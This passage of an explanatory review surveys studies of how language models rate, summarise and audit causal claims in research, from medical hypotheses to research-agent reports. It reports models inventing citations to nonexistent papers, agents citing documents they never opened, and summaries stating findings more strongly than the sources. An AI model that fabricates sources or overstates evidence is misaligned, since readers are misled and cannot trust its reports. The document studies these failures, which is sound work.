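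The researchers told each model to act as a doctor or medical researcher and rate the medicine's effectiveness from 0 to 100, without explaining its answer. The average rating was 76 for GPT-4o mini, 41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 33 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o mini never answered 0, while Claude did so 4.6% of the time and Gemini 20.5%.

Carro and colleagues treat any rating above 0 as a causal illusion, which is too strict for such small groups. With 26 and 6 patients, the 95% margin of error for ΔP is roughly ±44 percentage points, so the medicine might still help a great deal. A statistician would say that the list contains no evidence of a benefit, but the scale had no option for that answer. A model might have used 50 to mean "I can't tell", although the prompt defined it as "quite effective". Claude's median rating was exactly 50, but GPT-4o mini's average of 76 is harder to defend.

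Background knowledge doesn't explain the high ratings. It justifies a high rating for the lists about established drugs, such as paracetamol for fever, whatever the list shows, but ratings were at least as high for invented medicines such as "Glimber".

The experiment had no lists in which the medicine worked, so we can't tell whether GPT-4o mini's ratings didn't depend on the data or followed it but started too high. An effective medicine would have received 76 again in the first case and a higher rating, such as 95, in the second. The models also had to answer with only a number, without working through the counts, and all three are now old.

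*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) found a similar weakness. Seven models received two possible causes of a malfunction, the result each cause predicted, and the actual result. When the result clearly favoured one cause, six of the seven were right almost every time. When it favoured neither, models usually chose the cause whose prediction was numerically closer to the result. If they started with a hypothesis, they changed it without good reason in 5 to 13 of 43 such cases.

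Models may therefore interpret decisive evidence well but still overinterpret inconclusive evidence. Their stated confidence is also unreliable. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports that models could often tell likelier biological hypotheses from less likely ones, but gave poorly calibrated probabilities. Hypotheses that a model rates 80% likely may turn out to be true much more or much less often than that.

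### Finding support for medical hypotheses

*Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models* (Ahmed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight models could judge whether the medical literature supported 17 causal hypotheses, for example, that poor circulation in the veins causes chronic foot ulcers. The hypotheses came from research on diabetic patients who repeatedly return to emergency rooms. Four clinicians judged 11 of them true and 6 false.

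Accuracy ranged from 0.53 to 0.82. Most models had a recall of 1.0, meaning they accepted every true hypothesis, but specificity was only 0.17 to 0.50. GPT-4o was the exception, with a recall of 0.54. A program that always answered "yes" would get 11 of 17 right, an accuracy of 0.65, and five of the eight models got only 12 right.

There were six false hypotheses, so a model with a specificity of 0.17 rejected one of them and a model with 0.50 rejected three. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4% to 64% for one out of six, and from 12% to 88% for three out of six. Six hypotheses are far too few to rank the models, though none of the eight did well on them.

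The prompt also encouraged a "yes". It told the model to imagine being a researcher trying to provide evidence for the hypothesis, and asked for the three strongest papers if any existed. A neutral question might have produced more rejections. Some models gave good reasons when they rejected a hypothesis. Gemini Pro, for instance, dismissed a link between high blood lipids and vaccination because age, other illnesses and use of health care could explain it.

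Many of the papers the models cited did not exist. Mistral listed 46 papers, none of them real. Gemini Pro did best, with 28 real papers out of 48, and 21 of those supported the hypothesis. A correct "yes" was therefore often a guess or a recalled fact rather than a judgment based on the cited papers. The study is also an imperfect test of whether models can judge if evidence supports a causal claim, because they had to find the evidence themselves instead of weighing evidence they were given.

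### Auditing the assumptions behind a study

One can ask whether a paper supports each assumption that a causal claim depends on, instead of asking for a verdict on the claim itself. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes ARGUS, a system built to do this for difference-in-differences studies, which are common in climate-policy research.

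Difference-in-differences studies compare changes over time in places with and without a policy. Suppose one region taxes coffee and its neighbour does not. Strokes then rise from 50 to 56 per 10,000 people in the taxed region and from 40 to 43 in the other. The estimated effect of the tax is (56 − 50) − (43 − 40) = 3 extra strokes per 10,000. This is a causal effect only if strokes would have risen by the same amount in both regions without the tax, an assumption called parallel trends. There must also be no spillover, such as people crossing the border to buy cheaper coffee.

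ARGUS checks 11 points of this kind. For each one, it searches the paper for relevant passages. If it finds any, a language model (GPT-4o in the main tests) judges whether the evidence is adequate and rates the risk low, medium or high. If it finds none, ARGUS returns "unknown".

To create cases with known answers, the researchers wrote a sound study and planted one flaw at a time, either by rewriting a passage to describe a bad design or by deleting the evidence for an assumption. ARGUS found 8 of 11 flaws (73%), while a keyword search found 2. The three flaws ARGUS missed were all deletions, where it had no evidence to assess and answered "unknown". GPT-4o found all 11 when given the whole text and a separate prompt for each assumption. On a larger set of 33 flaws, ARGUS caught 89% of the flaws introduced by rewriting but only 45% of those introduced by deletion.

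On real papers, ARGUS was much too severe. Two people rated five economics papers on the same 11 points, 55 ratings in all. ARGUS gave a risk level for 33 of these, matching the human rating in 8 cases and giving a harsher one in the other 25. It rated 24 points as high risk, whereas the human raters rated only two of the 55 that way. Most of the harsh ratings arose when the search returned a loosely related passage and GPT-4o then classified the evidence as missing from the paper. ARGUS left the remaining 22 points as "unknown", although both people had found relevant evidence for 19 of them.

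Lowering "high" to "medium" whenever the search had gone badly raised the number of matches from 8 to 25. But answering "medium" every time would have matched 26, so the improvement does not show that ARGUS can tell strong papers from weak ones. The researchers also derived this rule from the same five papers.

Changing the model did not solve the problem. Claude Opus 4.8 caught every rewritten flaw, but it also gave the sound version a medium or high rating in 18 of 22 comparisons, so its recall was 1.00 and its specificity 0.18. Recall plus specificity minus 1 is zero for a model that cannot tell flawed from sound. It was 0.18 for Claude Opus 4.8 and about 0.80 for GPT-4o.

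All of this concerns how well a paper reports the support for its claims, and a badly reported study can still reach the right conclusion. ARGUS also has not been tested on its intended subject, because none of the real papers evaluated climate policy in the narrow sense.

### Why the results point in different directions

More of these studies find that models lean towards accepting causal claims than towards rejecting them. The models rated medicines as effective on data that showed no benefit, accepted most of the false medical hypotheses and changed their answers in response to results that favoured neither side. The main exceptions are the Claude models in CausalT3 and the ARGUS audit. What each prompt asked for and which claims it covered may partly explain the difference.

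| Study | What the prompt asked for | Sound claims included? | Unsound claims included? | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | A rating of effectiveness | No | Yes | Accepting |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Papers in support | Yes | Yes | Accepting |
| Okumura, practical | A plan, a pitch or advice | No | Yes, but mostly without the data | No specific doubts |
| Okumura, academic | A causal analysis | No | Yes | Almost none |
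| Chang, simplest part | A verdict on the claim | Yes | Yes | Rejecting (some models) |
| Zhang and colleagues | A check for inadequate evidence | Yes | Yes | Too severe |

Models were too accepting when asked for support or a rating of benefits, and too doubtful when asked to check for weaknesses. This is consistent with the idea that models lean toward the answer a question suggests. But the studies also differ in their models, subjects and scoring, so the pattern is only a correlation. The framing of the question also can't fully explain the results, because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave very different answers to the same questions in CausalT3.

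A direct test would vary the evidence and the question separately. Half the prompts would describe the coffee questionnaire, and the other half would describe a large randomized trial with the same result. In each half, some prompts would end with the question of whether the study shows that coffee prevents strokes, and the rest with the question of how a clinic should promote coffee to its patients. A model that judges evidence well would express more doubt about the questionnaire than about the trial with either question.

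## Experiments on whether summaries keep claims at their original strength

In summarization experiments from 2024 to 2026, language models often stated claims more strongly than the source did, especially when users asked for plain language or practical lessons. Asking for caution largely prevented this in recent models, but a general request to avoid inaccuracies made most older models overstate more. Many sources also overstated their own evidence, so a summary that repeated their claims accurately could still mislead readers.

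### How often the source overstates

Isch, Dörr and colleagues published the largest study of the problem in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. According to Silicon Canals, they searched five databases for social science articles with keywords typical of cross-sectional research, then removed studies that followed people over time or used quasi-experimental methods. The remaining 194,631 articles, published between 1980 and 2024, should have the weakest basis for causal claims.

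Of these articles, 46.3% used causal language about their own results in the title or abstract. The rate stayed near 20% until 2000 and passed 60% by 2024, when it was highest in business research (84%) and lowest in sociology (46%).

These figures come from a BERT classifier that the researchers trained on a set of articles labelled by GPT-4o. Measured against expert coders' labels, GPT-4o's labels had high precision but lower recall, so the true share may be slightly above 46%.

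Other checks suggest errors in the opposite direction. Two of the researchers read a sample of articles from prestigious journals and found that only 68% were strictly cross-sectional. Some of the rest may have had designs that justified causal words. The classifier also flagged causal language in 12.9% of articles in a journal that forbids causal claims. Even if all of those were errors, and the classifier erred equally often elsewhere, the overall share of articles with causal language would still be at least 38%.

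Full papers can contain causal claims that their abstracts leave out. The researchers compared abstracts with full texts in 100 articles. Of the 25 articles with purely descriptive abstracts, 11 made an unhedged causal claim somewhere in the full text. Here too, whether a summary is judged to keep a claim at its original strength can depend on which part of the paper it is compared with.

### What readers and GPT-4.1 wrote

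For the reader experiment mentioned earlier, Isch and colleagues recruited 1,105 American adults with at least a bachelor's degree. Each read one of 28 real abstracts from leading journals. Four groups received different versions:

- The original abstract, with its causal wording.
- The same content reworded as associations.
- The original with a note that the study was cross-sectional and could not establish causality on its own.
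- The original with that note and feedback, labelled as coming from an AI, on problems of interpretation.

A fifth group answered questions about their beliefs before and after reading an abstract.

All three changes made readers less likely to agree that the study provided causal evidence. The abstract reprinted by Marginal Revolution gives an effect of −0.4 for the note (95% confidence interval −0.56 to −0.19) and −0.3 for the rewording (−0.43 to −0.07). These intervals overlap too much to show which worked better. In every group, the average reader still leaned towards agreeing.

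Readers also summarized the study in their own words, and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, summarized the same texts. The table shows the share of summaries that were automatically coded as making a causal claim.

| Text to summarize | Readers | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 71.3% | 99.3% |
| Reworded as associations | 49.6% | 89.8% |
| Original with a note on method | 64.2% | 41.7% |
| Original with the note and feedback | 59.4% | 30.3% |

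The 99.3% does not show that GPT-4.1 distorted anything. The original abstracts already made causal claims, so a faithful summary had to repeat them.

The 89.8% figure does show distortion, because the reworded abstracts made no causal claims. Errors in the automatic coding could not account for it, since about 80% of the summaries would still be causal even if the coding had wrongly labeled half of all non-causal summaries as causal. But the result comes from one model and 28 abstracts. GPT-4.1 must have summarized each abstract several times, because one summary per abstract could not produce a figure such as 99.3%, and repeated summaries of the same text are not independent evidence.

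The texts with the note and the feedback combined a causal abstract with a warning against believing it. A summary without the causal claim respected the warning but left out the abstract's conclusion. GPT-4.1's lower rates on these texts therefore show that it responded to the warning, which is closer to judging whether a claim is warranted than to rewriting it faithfully.

Readers responded differently. The note had no statistically significant effect on their summaries, and only the rewording and the feedback clearly reduced causal claims. Half of those who read the reworded abstracts still wrote a causal summary, which fits the earlier finding that people infer causes from statements of association. The percentages can't be used to rank people against the model, because the two experiments addressed different questions.

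The effect on beliefs was smaller. Readers also said whether changing the first variable would change the second, and their answers did not differ clearly between versions. In the fifth group, beliefs shifted only slightly after reading. A single overstated summary may therefore misinform people about what a coffee study found without changing their views on coffee much. The experiment did not test the effect of reading dozens of such summaries.

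### Plain language and requests for caution

In a follow-up, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek Chat-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each summarized 100 articles. The researchers used four prompts. When they asked for plain language at an eighth-grade reading level, or for the study's real-world significance, every model's summaries contained unhedged causal claims more often than the abstracts did.

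This is better evidence of distortion than the 99.3% figure because it compares the summaries with their sources. Some summaries removed hedges, and others introduced a causal claim where the article had reported only an association.

A prompt that asked for caution brought the average rate down to 5.0%. The paper's main text names GPT-4.1 as an exception to this improvement, but a figure caption does not. Since the five rates average 5.0%, GPT-4.1's rate was at most 25%. The Annenberg School for Communication's *When Causality is Overstated, AI Can Help or Make It Worse* adds that, with some prompts, the models' summaries overstated causes less often than the papers' abstracts.

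However, a low rate of causal claims doesn't show that the summaries were faithful. All the articles were meant to be cross-sectional, so a model that replaced every causal verb with "is associated with" would have scored very well. Doing the same to a sound randomized trial of coffee would understate its findings. The follow-up included no such trials, so it can't show whether the request for caution made the models better at distinguishing causal from correlational findings or just made them weaken every claim.

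Giving the models the full paper instead of the abstract made no detectable difference with any prompt. The test used only 100 articles, so it could have missed a modest effect. But the result is plausible for social science, one of the fields where Thelwall did not find discussions to be more cautious than abstracts.

### Headlines and users with mistaken beliefs

In an earlier paper, *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2024) collected 100 abstracts about coincidental correlations, such as one between UFO sightings in Utah and the number of US patents. They told three models to act as journalists and write a catchy but honest headline for each abstract. Three of the researchers sorted the headlines by hand into the four usual categories, with good agreement (kappa = 0.80).

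Counting hedged claims, GPT-4o mini wrote causal headlines for 35% of the abstracts and Gemini 1.5 Pro for 34%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate. Carro and colleagues' larger study used 1,000 such abstracts and found rates of 35.4% for GPT-4o mini, 28.9% for Gemini and 17.5% for Claude. Telling the models to act as senior researchers writing for a university website made little difference to GPT-4o mini and Gemini, which both wrote causal headlines about 30% of the time.

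The researchers compare these rates with the 22% that Yu and colleagues found in press releases. But Yu and colleagues excluded hedged headlines, so "UFO sightings may drive innovation" would raise a model's rate but not the rate for press releases. Some of the abstracts also used causal wording, and readers may take a headline about Will Smith films powering Kosovo as a joke. The experiment shows that these 2024 models would write causal headlines about coincidences when asked to be catchy, but its rates are a poor guide to how often they would make causal claims in ordinary summaries.

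In another part of the 2024 study, the prompt wrongly described the finding as a "causal relationship". All three models then wrote causal headlines more often, and GPT-4o mini's rate increased the most (17%). Claude's rate remained below the other models' original rates.

*Narrative License*, a newer page from the University of Pennsylvania lab behind the 2026 study, reports that models can still describe the same paper differently depending on the user's attitudes. Someone who asks "How does coffee prevent strokes, according to this paper?" may therefore get a more causal summary than someone who asks what the paper found.

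### Broader claims are not always more causal

A summary can also exaggerate by applying a result to too many people. For example, a paper might report that coffee drinking "was associated with fewer strokes among 10,000 people over sixty", and a summary might say that it was associated with fewer strokes among adults in general.

| Summary | Broader? | More causal? |
|---|---|---|
| "Coffee drinking is associated with fewer strokes" | Yes | No |
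| "Coffee prevented strokes among the 10,000 people studied" | No | Yes |
| "Coffee prevents strokes" | Yes | Yes |

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured breadth. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading medical and general science journals. A conclusion counted as broad if it had at least one of three features:

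- It was generic, describing a whole category without saying how many or which members ("coffee drinkers have fewer strokes").
- It was in the present tense, which extends a result beyond the sample studied.
- It recommended an action ("people over sixty should drink coffee").

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion. The table shows how many of the models' summaries of those abstracts did.

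| Model | Simple request | "Step by step" | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

The study's best-known result, that ChatGPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases, comes from subtracting the 20 broad originals. The range is wide partly because it combines results from different prompts. When the prompt asked for accuracy, the three models overgeneralized in 60% to 73% of cases.

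Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tended to be worse. That was true of these three, but not of ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were also new at the time and produced only 41 and 40 broad conclusions with the simple request.

Specialists were much less likely than the models to draw broad conclusions in their summaries. GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarized 100 full medical articles that specialists had already summarized for NEJM Journal Watch, a service for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the specialists' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). For example, if half of the specialists' summaries had contained a broad conclusion, this odds ratio would mean that 83% of the models' summaries did.

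Specialists writing for doctors also set a high standard for comparison. Peters and Chin-Yee note that university press offices have stronger incentives to exaggerate, so the models might have done better in a comparison with press releases.

These results are little evidence of how often models turned correlations into causes. In one pair of texts, an abstract reported that bariatric surgery "was associated with" less cancer, and DeepSeek changed this to "is associated with". The change to the present tense counts as overgeneralization, but the claim is still correlational. In another pair, the abstract reported that each healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of diabetes among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy lifestyle choice "significantly lowers the risk". This claim is also more causal than the original, but the coding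 recorded only the change of tense.

Recommendations are the kind of broad conclusion most closely tied to causation. The older models, at least, turned a description into a recommendation in no more than 5% of summaries.

As of December 2026, no one appears to have repeated this experiment with newer models. The closest recent evidence on breadth is *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026), which found that research agents often write conclusions stronger or broader than their sources support. In Peters and Chin-Yee's tests, summaries by Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in breadth. But in the more recent five-model follow-up, Claude Sonnet 4.6, like the other models, strengthened causal claims when asked for plain language.

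### Spin in reports of medical trials

Randomized trials can support causal claims, but their abstracts sometimes include claims of benefit that the results don't support, which researchers call spin. Suppose a trial finds no significant difference in strokes between people assigned to drink coffee and people assigned to avoid it. An abstract with spin might describe coffee as "a promising option" because one subgroup slept better.

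Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, tested 22 models on 30 cancer trials in which the treatment had no significant effect on any main outcome. Each trial had two abstracts, the original with spin and a version that experts had rewritten to remove it. Both used names such as "treatment A", so the models could not rely on prior information about a drug.

On average, the models correctly identified whether an abstract contained spin 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 97%. Yet spin influenced the models even when they could detect it. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated a treatment's benefit an average of 3.38 points higher after reading the version with spin. In an earlier study with the same abstracts, human experts rated it 0.71 points higher.

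Some difference in ratings is reasonable because the two versions did not contain exactly the same facts. In one pair, only the neutral version gave the death rates. But the experts' ratings of the same pairs changed much less.

The models also summarized the abstracts at a ten-year-old's reading level. Three models rated the treatments from these summaries alone. Their ratings were 2.47 to 4.32 points higher when the original abstract contained spin, close to the gaps for the abstracts themselves. The summaries therefore preserved the spin, but Yun and colleagues could not tell whether they added more. No human readers rated the summaries.

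As with GPT-4.1's summaries of causal abstracts, a check that compares only the summary with the abstract will find nothing wrong.

### Telling a model what to look for

Instructions seem to work better when they name a specific problem. In Peters and Chin-Yee's experiment, the request "do not introduce any inaccuracies" raised the odds of a broad conclusion by a factor of 1.90 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26), though Claude was the exception. They suggest this is like people thinking of a pink elephant more when they try not to, but they did not test this.

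A simpler possibility is that the models did not treat a change of tense or scope as an inaccuracy. That could explain why the request didn't help, but not why it made things worse. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%, but many chatbots don't let users change it.

The request for caution in the 2026 follow-up worked better, and so did a prompt about spin. When Yun and colleagues told models to decide first whether an abstract contained spin and then rate the treatment, the average gap between ratings for the versions with and without spin fell from 3.38 to 1.14 points. In one example, GPT-4o mini's rating fell from 7 to 4 for the version with spin and from 3 to 2 for the version without it.

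Both ratings fell in that example, so the prompt may partly have made the model more suspicious in general. Because every treatment in the test had failed on its main outcomes, excessive suspicion would not have lowered the score. The prompt also helped less on a second set of 150 abstracts from other medical fields, for which GPT-4o had written the neutral versions.

Another way to prevent distortion is to have a second model check the rewritten text. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, tested this on 80 short passages by making one change in each, such as "some streams" to "all streams" or "often" to "always". Half of the changes concerned possibility or necessity, such as "may persist" to "will persist". Four models judged whether the meaning had stayed the same, first with only that change and then with the rest of the passage reworded too. In a third test, the prompt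 listed what to check, including certainty, frequency, scope and causal claims.

The table shows how often each model wrongly approved the altered passage.

| Checking model | Planted change only | Whole passage reworded | Reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |
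| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |

Rewording the surrounding text made the change much harder to detect, even though the altered sentence was the same in both tests. DeepSeek sometimes detected the change but approved it anyway. In one explanation, it described the change as a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift".

The checklist worked very well for three of the four models, but the test included no good paraphrases of a whole passage, so it does not show how often the models would reject faithful summaries. A checker that rejected most of them would be of little use. The only texts with unaltered content were copies with an added heading, and GLM accepted just 69 of 77 of those when it had the checklist. None of the planted changes turned a correlation into a cause, so the results apply most directly to dropped hedges.

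### Why models strengthen claims

If models habitually remove hedges, scientific writing should contain fewer of them now that many scientists write with AI. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% less common in machine learning abstracts, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. There was no matching increase in assertive words, which the researchers interpret as a sign that models remove hedges. But *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) found that hedges declined in AI, statistics and quantitative biology and increased in medical preprints. Word counts also can't show whether a model or a person removed a hedge, or whether stronger evidence had made it unnecessary.

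One proposed cause is the text that models learn from. Nearly half of the cross-sectional abstracts in the 2026 study used causal language, and press releases add more. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that models pick up scientists' tendency to overgeneralize. They note that the models behaved consistently in repeated tests, but any lasting cause would produce that consistency. Claude probably learned from much of the same public text as its competitors, yet it broadened far fewer conclusions, so training text may explain what models write by default but not the differences between them.

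Chat models may also overgeneralize because developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people may prefer a confident, widely applicable answer to a hedged one. Peters and Chin-Yee cite research in which such training made models express unwarranted confidence. They also point out that ChatGPT-4.5, then a research preview, overgeneralized less than most finished models. This is weak support, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a finished product and did about as well.

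The effects of different prompts fit this explanation better. Models made stronger claims when asked about real-world significance, and they raised fewer doubts in Okumura's practical scenarios than in academic ones. But these results show only that the request affects how cautious the models are. To show that training on ratings is the cause, researchers would have to compare the same model before and after that training, which none of these experiments did.

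Shortening a text could also strengthen its claims, because qualifications take up space. Okumura defines causal caution as admitting that the evidence is insufficient, naming specific obstacles such as confounding, and proposing further research. A two-sentence summary of the coffee questionnaire has no room for all three, and "prevents" is shorter than "is associated with a lower risk of". The most common change in Peters and Chin-Yee's data was from a statement about a specific group to a generic one, which we would expect when a writer cuts words.

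The five-model follow-up found that summaries of full papers did not overstate more than summaries of abstracts, even though they leave out far more. This suggests that compression is not the main cause, although the models may have relied on the abstract within each paper. Claims can also change when a text stays the same length. The rewritten passages in Kaliutau's experiment were typically 99% as long as the originals, and the model that wrote them had instructions to keep every fact and qualification. A review of 24 of these passages found a possible change of meaning beyond the planted one in 20.

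## What this means for AI-assisted literature review

Each finding in a literature review goes through several steps, and a language model can change "associated with" to "prevents" at more than one of them. Research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations, often draw stronger conclusions than their sources support. Models that rate the quality of studies often agree poorly with experts, although the experts also disagree with one another. No one appears to have tracked causal wording through a whole AI-assisted review, so some precautions are based on tests of single steps or on inference.

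### Where each task arises

*Integrating large language models in systematic reviews* (Hasan, Saadi and colleagues, 2024) divides the work a model can do in a review into selection, extraction, judgement, analysis and narration. Labelling claims as causal or correlational belongs mainly to extraction, judging whether the evidence warrants them to judgement and analysis, and rewriting them faithfully to narration. The table applies this breakdown to a review of whether coffee prevents strokes.

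| Step | What a model might do | Task | Tested so far? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Find papers on coffee and stroke | None directly | Effect of causal search words: apparently not |
| Screening | Keep the papers that address the question | Labelling, if the model goes by what papers claim | Finding eligible studies: yes. Effect of causal wording: apparently not |
| Data extraction | Copy or paraphrase each finding | Labelling, and faithful rewriting if it paraphrases | On single sentences and abstracts |
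| Appraisal | Rate how far to trust each study | Warrant judgment | Yes, against expert reviewers |
| Synthesis | Work out what the studies show together | Warrant judgment and faithful rewriting | Yes, for overstatement in general |
| Write-up | Write the abstract and conclusions | Faithful rewriting | Yes, on summaries of single papers |

Searching and screening can miss relevant studies because of how researchers word them. A search for "effect of coffee on stroke" could miss papers that mention only associations. Some of those would be trials, since "associate" was the most common linking word even in the randomized trials that Haber and colleagues reviewed. A model told to keep only "causal studies" could also wrongly exclude observational papers whose abstracts don't make their causal aim explicit. The model should screen papers by their research question and study design rather than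 by their verbs.

In other respects, models can screen papers very well. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Bobrovitz, 2025) describes otto-SR, a system that took two days to redo 12 health research reviews published by Cochrane. The system wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review and found a median of two eligible studies that the original reviewers had probably missed. Its results made a finding statistically significant in two reviews and removed significance in one. But a team working this quickly will probably read fewer of the papers itself, so it is less likely to notice errors in the later steps.

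### How small losses build up

If extraction, synthesis and write-up each keep associational wording 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, or about 73%, of associational findings would keep that wording through all three steps. In a review with 40 such findings, about 11 would end up stated too strongly.

The errors may not be independent. The share of findings that survive could be as high as 90% if the same awkward sentences cause the model to fail at every step, or as low as 70% if no two steps fail on the same finding. The calculation also assumes that no later step restores the lost wording, which is plausible when each step receives only the previous step's output.

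GPT-4.1 made causal claims in about 90% of its summaries of abstracts that researchers had reworded to describe associations. That figure is only an illustration, and newer models did much better when asked to be cautious.

For 90% of the findings to survive three independent steps, each step would have to keep about 96.5% of those it receives. It may be easier to stop the losses from accumulating by having the model write its conclusions from the papers' original sentences instead of its own earlier paraphrases. Then only errors in the last step affect the conclusions.

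### Reports by research agents

Singha Roy and colleagues tested whether the conclusions of research agents match the documents they cite. Their measure, SmoothScore, has four stages:

1. A model picks out a report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, and copies them with their hedges.
2. For each conclusion, one agent searches the cited documents for support, and another searches them for anything that contradicts or limits it.
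3. A model groups the evidence by topic, so that findings on the same point can be compared.
4. GPT-5 compares the conclusion with the evidence and scores it from 1 to 5.

A conclusion that scores 1 can stand as written, and one that scores 2 needs a caveat. One that scores 3 needs an important change, such as to its scope, confidence or "causal attribution". At 4 the conclusion needs substantial narrowing or rebalancing, and at 5 it needs replacing. If an agent cited several cohort studies and the genetic study that found no link between coffee and stroke, then concluded that "coffee protects against stroke", the conclusion would probably deserve at least a 3.

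The researchers ran seven systems on 125 questions from four datasets and scored about 5,700 conclusions. The table gives the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more, as a range from the lowest dataset to the highest.

| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 25–27% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with web search | 23–32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 45–54% |
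| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 46–60% |
| DR Tulu (open model) | 59–68% |
| QUEST (open model) | 55–73% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% |

The ranking of the systems is more trustworthy than the percentages. Two researchers scored 73 conclusions from three of the systems without knowing which system had written each one. GPT-5 gave the same score as one of them 56% of the time, about as often as the two researchers agreed with each other (58%). But that researcher confirmed only 62% of the conclusions that GPT-5 had scored 3 or more, and gave averages of 1.96 for Luna and 2.71 for Gemini, which are closer together than GPT-5's 1.71 and 3.04. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked the three systems in the same order but gave even Luna an average of 2.88, so the percentages would have been very different with another judge.

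SmoothScore measures overstatement in general, and the researchers do not report how much of that overstatement is causal. Many of the questions were also about which of two machine learning methods is more promising, so the rates may not hold for reviews of health research.

The judge also uses only the cited documents as evidence, so a report that repeats a paper's unwarranted causal claim can score 1. Unless those documents contain reasons to doubt the claim, SmoothScore doesn't test whether it is warranted.

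One pattern the researchers describe can occur only when a text combines several sources. An agent takes findings that are each supported and combines them into a conclusion that nobody tested. Suppose one paper reports that coffee drinkers exercise more, and another that exercise prevents strokes. "Coffee prevents strokes by getting people to exercise" has a citation for each half, but neither paper shows that coffee makes anyone exercise. Checking each citation separately would miss the problem.

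### Citing papers without opening them

The agents often cited documents they had not opened. On one dataset, Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Each wrote more than 40 of its 65 reports without opening any page. Luna worked mostly from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters, which might include a paper's conclusion but rarely its methods.

Singha Roy and colleagues tested whether reading would help by giving the agents the full text of the documents they had cited, instructions to match their claims to the evidence, or both.

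| Condition | Luna: conclusions scoring 3 or more | Sonnet 5: conclusions scoring 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Original report | 29% | 61% |
| Instructions only | 26% | 44% |
| Full text only | 23% | 51% |
| Full text and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Giving models both the full text and instructions removed more than half of the overstated conclusions, and neither did nearly as well alone. This fits the earlier finding that giving models the full paper instead of the abstract made no detectable difference to how often their summaries overstated causation. Models may need both access to a paper's qualifications and instructions to use them.

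SmoothScore penalizes only overstatement, so an agent that weakened every claim to "may be related" would also improve its score. It is reassuring that the reports from full text were longer and that the published example keeps its main point and adds specific conditions, but a few examples can't rule out excessive caution elsewhere.

### Rating the quality of studies

Risk of bias is the risk that flaws in a study's design or conduct have distorted its result. Reviewers rate it with standard tools that break down the judgment of whether a study's evidence supports a causal claim into smaller questions, such as whether the researchers adjusted for confounders. Cochrane's tools for randomized trials are RoB 1 and its more demanding successor, RoB 2. ROBINS-I is for non-randomized studies of interventions, and the Newcastle-Ottawa Scale is often used for cohort studies.

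*Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026) compared four models' ratings of 200 trials with the published ratings. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues, 2026) compared the ratings OpenAI's o3 gave 50 trials with those of the original reviewers and those of a new panel that had not seen the original ratings.

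Hasan and colleagues tested GPT-4 on observational research using ROBINS-I. Wang, Murad and Rajjo later tested Claude, Gemini and GPT models on 171 studies with the same tool. *Assessing risk of bias of cohort studies with large language models* (Xia, Lai and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 30 cohort studies with a modified Newcastle-Ottawa Scale.

| Study | Tool | Models | Agreement with experts |
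|---|---|---|---|
| Nyrhi and colleagues | RoB 1 | o3, DeepSeek v3, Grok 3, Gemini Flash 2.0 | Kappa 0.27–0.39 |
| Nyrhi and colleagues | RoB 2 | The same four | Kappa 0.06–0.13 |
| Gandhi and colleagues | RoB 2 | o3 | Weighted kappa 0.23 with the panel, 0.14 with the original reviewers |
| Hasan and colleagues | ROBINS-I | GPT-4 | 61% of overall ratings |
| Wang and colleagues | ROBINS-I | Gemini, GPT | 40% (Gemini) and 23% (GPT) of overall ratings |
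| Xia and colleagues | Modified Newcastle-Ottawa | GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Moonshot-v1 | 81–83% of items |

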